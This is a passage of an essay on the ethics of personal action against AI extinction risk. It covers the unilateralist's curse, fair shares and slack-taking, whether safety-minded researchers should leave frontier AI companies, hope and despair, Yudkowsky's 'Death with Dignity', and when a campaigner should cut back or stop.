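If only ten people were considering it, the chance would be about 40%. So a movement can become more likely to do something foolish as it grows, even if its members are no more foolish than before. AI developers face the same problem. If ten companies could each release a dangerous model, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release one first.

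Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should move towards what the group would decide, for example by discussing the plan and accepting a majority vote. If discussion is impossible, she should ask why nobody else has acted, and act only if the case looks much stronger than she would require if nobody else could act. Consulting people who already agree with her will not help much, because they probably share her mistakes. A Stop AI member planning a blockade would learn more from someone at PauseAI, whose reputation would suffer if the blockade went wrong.

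Following the principle can be a mistake, because groups can be wrong too. The staff of an AI company might all have reasons to stay quiet, and Coxon would have said nothing if he had always deferred to them. But other people could check and answer what he wrote, and his resignation forced nothing on anyone. The warning applies most strongly to irreversible acts that one person can take alone, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights to prove the model is dangerous. It hardly applies to the reporter's phone call or to a signature on a petition, which achieve nothing unless many other people independently decide to do the same.

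## How much to give, and how to keep going without expecting success

Suppose the arts reporter makes her phone call, asks a few friends to do the same and goes to a rally. She may then wonder why she should stop there. If everyone's life is at stake, ten minutes looks like a very small contribution, and an hour a week doesn't look much better.

### Whether morality asks for everything

The strict version of Singer's principle, which he illustrated with the pond, would require a great deal of her. Finley (2023) explains in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* that it requires people to keep giving until giving more would leave them worse off than those they are helping. An AI catastrophe could kill everybody, so almost anything she gives up is smaller than the loss she is trying to prevent. Repeated calls to the same office soon lose their effect, but she would still have to do more, because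 she could recruit other callers or take a second job and donate the wages.

Even the strict principle has to allow a campaigner some rest, since she will be no use later if she exhausts herself now. But it allows rest only to keep her effective, so she would have to give up any friendship that didn't make her a better campaigner.

Garrett Cullity thinks such an extreme demand undermines itself. He makes the argument in his book *The moral demands of affluence*, and Murphy and Driver (2007) discuss it under the same title. One of the main reasons to save a person's life is that she can go on to have friendships and pursue projects. If it were wrong for the helper to pursue these things, she would have no good reason to help other people get them. Extinction would destroy the music and theatre that the reporter writes about, and it would be odd if that danger made it wrong for her to care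 about them.

This argument justifies keeping some ordinary life but doesn't establish how much. People rightly give up a lot in an emergency, and if Coxon is right about the end of the decade, this one may be short. A few hard years are easier to justify than a lifetime of them, but nobody can promise a campaigner that the danger will be over by 2030.

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that the real problem with utilitarianism is that it makes unfair demands on the people who comply with it when others don't. He sees helping as a shared project in which each person owes only her fair share, the amount she would have to do if everyone did their part, even when others do nothing.

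### When others do nothing

Suppose that getting a good AI law through Congress would take 1,000,000 hours of citizens' work. If a million people share the work equally, each has to do:

1,000,000 hours ÷ 1,000,000 people = 1 hour

If only 10,000 people help, each has to do:

1,000,000 hours ÷ 10,000 people = 100 hours

On Murphy's view, each helper owes one hour in both cases. In the second case, the helpers would finish 1% of the work, and none of them would have done anything wrong.

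Many philosophers think that people sometimes have to take up the slack by doing work that others have wrongly left undone. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, uses a standard example in which Jane and John find two children drowning, and each ought to save one. John refuses, and Jane could save the second child with little sacrifice. Murphy accepts that Jane doesn't have to save the second child, which most people find very hard to believe. It may be unfair for Jane to suffer for John's failure, but the philosophy blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) points out that the child shouldn't suffer for it either, and the child has much more to lose.

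Horton thinks fairness still counts, but how much depends on the size of the extra sacrifice. Saving the second child requires very little more from Jane, so her complaint is weak and the child's life easily outweighs it. If the extra sacrifice were large enough, the complaint might matter more, even when a great deal was at stake. On this view, requiring a second hour from the reporter is much easier to justify than requiring a hundredth.

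Finley agrees that having to take up slack is unfair, but he blames the people who leave it. He uses a real example. In 2013, a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 of them died. Italy began a naval rescue operation, credited with saving some 200,000 people in a year, and then asked the rest of the European Union to share the burden. Finley thinks that people who shirk a rescue wrong both those in danger and the rescuers who have to do more.

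One of the 990,000 people who stayed at home could reply that an hour of his work would have saved each helper only about a third of a second. Finley answers with an idea Alvin Goldman developed for voting. Each vote for the winner contributes to the result even if it doesn't decide it. In the same way, each person's inaction contributes to the helpers' heavier load.

Anja Karnein also accepts that slack-taking is unfair and that the shirkers remain responsible for their part. But she thinks that what a helper owes people in danger is separate from what the shirkers owe the helper. On her view, Jane should save the second child and confront John afterwards.

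The political theorist Stemplowska, writing about refugees, reports David Miller's view that people who have done their fair share have no enforceable duty to take up the slack left by others, though they still have a humanitarian obligation to do more. An enforceable duty is one that others may rightly compel a person to fulfil. Stemplowska thinks that taking up slack can be enforceable too, under some conditions. Their dispute matters a great deal for governments that divide up refugees, but less for the reporter, because nobody proposes to force citizens to phone Congress, and both philosophers think she can have a moral reason to do more than an hour.

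| View | What each helper owes if only 10,000 help |
|---|---|
| Singer's strict principle | 100 hours, and more if others drop out |
| Murphy | 1 hour |
| Miller | 1 hour that others may enforce, and possibly more out of humanity |
| Karnein and Stemplowska | More than 1 hour, and up to 100 if the burden is reasonable |
| Horton | More than 1 hour, but each further hour is harder to require |

*The weight of fairness* (Bajaj 2019) finds problems with both sides, including that refusing to take up any slack can show callous disregard for people in dire need. That seems right when the extra burden is small. The example also doesn't specify whether unfinished work is worth anything. If 10,000 hours would bring the law no closer, Murphy's single hour is wasted, and Valentini would excuse the reporter from it. But the hour does some good if even a failed bill makes the next one easier to pass.

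Recruiting can make up for slack better than working longer. If each of the 10,000 helpers persuaded nine other people to join, 100,000 people could finish the job in 10 hours each. A helper who can find nine recruits in less than 90 hours therefore saves herself time and spreads the burden more fairly.

Countries also face the question of slack. *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, a 2011 article on climate change, accepts that it is unfair for some countries to make up for others' failure to cut emissions, but argues that the threat to human rights gives them a reason to do it. The argument applies only partly to AI. A country that does more than its share of alignment research helps everyone, but one that slows its own developers by more than its share might put a less careful rival in the lead.

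### Family, work and other causes

A hundred hours is about two hours a week for a year, which is manageable for some people but impossible for a single parent with two jobs. Under Finley's account of rescue, what a person must do depends on her abilities, the size of the need, the total burden she can reasonably bear, and how much others can be expected to do.

Suppose the reporter has a young daughter. Thousands of people can phone Congress, but very few can be a parent to this child, so the daughter has a special claim on her mother, much as a patient has on an assigned doctor in Goodin's hospital. A call to Congress could also protect the daughter, since extinction would kill her too, but on the earlier figures it has only about a 1 in 500 million chance of preventing extinction, and nearly all of its expected benefit goes to strangers. The daughter certainly benefits from an evening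 with her mother.

Many newspapers also restrict their reporters' political activity, so she should check the rules before she signs a petition or joins a march. She may do more good by reporting well on what AI is doing to local musicians than by resigning to campaign.

Other causes also have a claim on a citizen's time and money. The stakes are larger for AI, but there is much better evidence that an hour or a dollar spent on malaria nets helps. A person who already spends her evenings volunteering at a hospice does nothing wrong if she stays there. Still, few people have to abandon another cause to find one hour for AI, and the first contact with an undecided lawmaker is probably worth more than the tenth.

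An hour or two a month seems reasonable for someone with ordinary influence and some free time. That comes to 12 to 24 hours a year, well above the fair share in the example and well below 100. No theory produces this number, and a person with a sick parent or a new baby could reasonably do much less.

### What people inside the companies owe

Fair shares don't have to be equal. In another of Finley's cases, three children are drowning, and one swimmer can save two as easily as the other can save one, so the stronger swimmer's share is two. Power is also the first of Young's parameters. People who work at the leading AI companies have far more power over the danger than the reporter does, and many of them also contribute to it.

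Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, has asked people at frontier AI companies who care about safety to resign. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 8 October, is addressed to researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. He admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He thinks safety efforts at the companies are not slowing the race enough, partly because they can conflict with making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that the United States must beat China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He does not expect governments to regulate in time.

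Bengio also wants people to join him. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. His interest in recruiting people doesn't make his argument wrong, but his advice is better if LawZero's approach works, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

He grants that there are real reasons to stay, especially insiders' information and resources. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk for years at a large charitable funder, gives a fuller defence. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he explains why he was joining the company to help design the character of its AI, Claude. He put the chance that such technology destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence. One reader commented that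 the post read like a complete case against taking the job. Carlsmith still judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can study frightening behaviour in the newest models and share the evidence. He also thinks a slowdown needs people who will use the time to make AI safer.

The kind of work matters more than the employer. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in 2024) argues that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI, and suggests avoiding such jobs. Jobs in safety research or security can reduce the risk even if the company increases it overall. The guide gives little weight to George the chemist's excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably do the harmful work less well.

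Staff who stay can also act together. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Huamani reports that in September workers at several companies urged their executives to pause, and some researchers formed a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Amodei called for a slowdown within days of Coxon's resignation, though this doesn't show that the staff persuaded him. Staff who leave and those who stay can also strengthen one another, as Coxon and the senior colleagues who publicly backed him did.

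Some people have found a position between the two. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes his move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. At METR he can use what he learned at Anthropic without depending on that company's success, although outside evaluators see only what the companies show them.

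Bengio's case is convincing for an engineer whose main work is making models more capable. It is weaker for someone who can delay an unsafe release or find out why a model misbehaved, if her managers listen to her. She also needs to be able to quit, which high pay and gradually vesting shares can make difficult. Carlsmith therefore planned to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave and could bear a fall in the value of his Anthropic shares. He also said he would have a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing publicly as he wanted.

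### Why a huge problem discourages small help

The reporter has no shares to give up, and is more likely to stop because she feels useless. Psychologists call one version of this feeling pseudoinefficacy, in which people become less willing to help someone when they think about the others they are not helping.

Arithmetic of Compassion's *Pseudoinefficacy* describes an experiment in which people saw a picture and description of a hungry girl in Africa and could donate to help her. A second group also read statistics about the millions of other Africans at risk of starvation, and gave less. The researchers concluded that people gave less because a donation felt too small to matter beside the whole problem. Another possible explanation is that the statistics made people think more coolly and feel less sympathy. Either way, the statistics did not change how much the girl needed food.

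The comparison with AI is imperfect because the girl gets a meal even if the famine continues, while the reporter's call doesn't make any particular person safer. Her feeling that she can't make a difference is therefore not simply a mistake. But the size of the catastrophe is no evidence that her call is useless. She should judge it by whether it might influence one office's position on one bill, which will probably also make it easier to call. The same goes for asking friends to help. A campaigner who talks for half an hour about eight billion deaths and then mentions a phone number may make the call seem pointless.

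### Hope without confidence

Immanuel Kant thought that good people could lose their resolve if they saw no prospect of success. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he imagines a righteous man who believes in neither God nor an afterlife. The man tries to do good, but he sees deceit and violence everywhere, and poverty, disease and early death strike honest people as readily as anyone else. Kant thought the man could stay committed only if he believed in a God who makes his goal attainable.

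The philosopher Andrew Chignell finds a less demanding idea in Kant. On his reading, a person can rationally hope for something without thinking it likely, as long as she isn't in a position to be certain that it's impossible. In *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory* (2020), Chignell applies Kant's concern about despair to people who suspect that refusing factory-farmed chicken changes nothing. In later work he suggests that a hopeful person and a despairing one may agree about the odds, but the first focuses on the fact that the outcome is possible and the second on how unlikely it is.

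Hope about AI easily meets this standard, because nobody can be certain that catastrophe is unavoidable. The standard may be too easy to meet, since it also permits the hope that friendly aliens will arrive in time. The reporter may hope under this standard, but she can't use it to decide which hopes to act on.

Adrienne Martin's *How We Hope* (2014) is more informative about how hope affects action. She compares two cancer patients who join an early drug trial, each with perhaps a 1% chance of benefiting. Both want to be cured and they agree about the odds, but one takes part mainly to help future patients and the other mainly for the chance of a cure. Martin concludes that hope must be more than wanting something and thinking it possible. A hopeful person also treats the chance as good enough to include the outcome in her plans and daydreams. She can do this without raising her estimate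 of the odds, but she should have a backup plan. The reporter could plan what her group will do if the bill gets a hearing and what it will do if the bill dies in committee, and she should keep paying into her pension.

In *Climate Change: Against Despair* (2014), Catriona McKinnon considers people who despair, or lose hope, because they think that personal cuts in emissions are ineffective or that their own cuts cannot make a difference. She argues that neither judgement is sound, and that hope is also useful because it helps people act effectively. People who despair about AI can make a similar mistake when they conclude that Congress can't act because it probably won't. The claim that hope is useful is less secure, because hopeful people may also relax and leave the work to others.

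In *Mobilizing Hope* (2022), Darrel Moellendorf looks for "hope-makers", facts that give people reason to think success is possible, such as cheaper renewable energy in the case of climate change. This is the most useful account for a campaigner because she can check whether the facts still hold. In December 2026 the hope-makers for AI include state safety laws, the hotline between Washington and Beijing, and rival chief executives' public support for a slowdown. Facts that make success look less likely include the lack of a federal law and the companies' declining ability to monitor their models' reasoning.

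None of these accounts requires a complete plan. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes a personal crisis over whether he should have worked on AI. He considered becoming an anti-AI activist and taking his book on neural networks offline, but decided that these would be reflexes unless he first understood the problem better. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 about whether humanity could survive its technology: "To ask in advance for a complete recipe would be unreasonable." Von Neumann expected safety to come from a long series of small, correct decisions. That is encouraging to anyone who can contribute only small ones, though it assumes that people will survive their mistakes long enough to correct them.

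### "Death with Dignity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a way to keep working with almost no hope of success in "Death with Dignity", a post from April Fools' Day 2022. He treated humanity's failure to align AI as almost certain and proposed that people value their efforts by how much those efforts raise the odds of survival, however low the odds are. Despite the date, the views in the post were close to what he was saying elsewhere.

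He measures dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. The last column below assumes eight billion people.

| Change in the chance of survival | Bits of dignity | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.02% | About 1 | 800,000 |
| 1% to 2% | About 1 | 80 million |
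| 50% to 67% | About 1 | 1.3 billion |

This logarithmic scale makes sense if survival requires several things to go right. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance, so the chance of all five happening is 1 in 100,000. Someone who raises one of them to 20% improves the overall chance only to 1 in 50,000, a change too small to see on an ordinary graph. But survival can't become likely without improvements like this one, and they show up as progress on this scale.

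Yudkowsky doesn't mean that people should calmly accept death, since that wouldn't improve the odds of survival. He also warns against pretending that a favourite plan will work, and against using hopelessness to justify desperate acts.

One objection is that the slogan may encourage people to give up. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, raised it that month in a post called "Don't Die with Dignity; Instead Play to Your Outs". In card games, an out is a card that could still rescue a losing player. A good player identifies the outs and plays so as to win if one comes. Ladish prefers this image because it keeps people's attention on winning. The two approaches would often lead to the same act, so the disagreement is mostly about psychology, and the same phrase may well steady some people and demoralize others.

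Others object that Yudkowsky is much too confident of failure, since the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk at only 3%. But his scale doesn't depend on his pessimism. Raising the chance of survival from 97% to 98.5% also doubles the odds, and would save 120 million lives in expectation.

A more serious problem is that bits don't measure how much good an act does. The three changes in the table earn the same dignity, but the last saves more than a thousand times as many lives as the first. Someone who has already decided to work on AI risk can use the scale to see that slow progress is still progress, but the reporter can't use it to decide whether to spend her evening on AI or at the hospice. For that she needs the expected benefits, with all the doubts about estimating them.

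Yudkowsky himself did not act as if he had given up. Three years later, he and Soares published a book calling for an international ban.

### Taking on too much

Campaigners can also go wrong by feeling responsible for everything. Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of PauseAI, has written about this over-responsibility, in which people blame themselves for the danger and take each setback as proof that they haven't tried hard enough. In the discussion of her essay, someone describes being able to "breathe again" on remembering that the threat of superintelligence is neither their fault nor a sign of too little effort.

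Expected value calculations can strengthen this feeling. The estimate that a ten-minute call saves 16 lives in expectation rests on guesses, and nobody dies because the reporter watches a film, but the estimate can still make a free evening seem like letting many people die. Young separates responsibility from blame, which lets the reporter accept a share of the work without thinking that she caused the problem.

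When a reader suggested that Elmore values right action regardless of results, she replied that she is a utilitarian and that consequences matter. She thinks good consequences depend on discipline, knowing one's own power, and avoiding situations where one could justify bad actions. This is sensible advice for anyone who feels that the world's survival depends on them, since that belief makes it easy to excuse almost anything. The reporter has more reason to think the danger is not their fault than an engineer who is training the next model.

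### When to change method, cut back or stop

Someone who expects no visible success needs another way to tell whether to continue. One solution is to choose a review date in advance, perhaps every three months for an active campaigner and every six for someone who only contacts lawmakers. She can then stop asking herself the question every time she reads bad news. At each review she should check:

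1. What the lawmakers she contacted have done in public since the last review.
2. Whether new evidence has changed her view of the danger or of the measure she supports.
3. How many hours and how much money she has spent, compared with the limit she set.
4. Whether her family, job or health is suffering.
5. Whether she is now willing to do things that she would have refused to do when she started.

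| What she finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Her representative is firmly opposed, or has ignored two requests | Change method: try a state legislator or recruit in another district |
| Her group's tactics are turning people against its cause | Change method, or change groups |
| She is over her limit, or people who depend on her are suffering | Cut back to a level she could keep up for years |
| Many more people have joined | Cut back if she wants to, because there is less slack |
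| The law has passed and officials are enforcing it | Stop that campaign, and consider whether another needs her |
| Good evidence shows that the danger is small, or that the measure would increase it | Stop, and tell the people she recruited |
| She has begun to excuse threats or dishonesty | Stop at once, and talk to someone outside the movement |

A bill's failure alone doesn't put her in any of these rows. If a call has a 1 in 5 million chance of getting a law passed, she should expect to see no result even if the call was well worth making. Her group can learn more than she can. If a thousand calls to undecided offices produce no co-sponsors, no meetings and no change in what the members say, the group has good evidence that its method isn't working.

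It helps to write down the conditions for stopping at the start and show them to a friend who is less worried about AI. Bengio's love of his research led him to believe for years that the danger was remote. A campaigner who has spent two years warning about extinction, and made most of her friends that way, has similar reasons to keep believing it is near. If she decides to stop, she can schedule one more review for a year later, in case the evidence has changed again.
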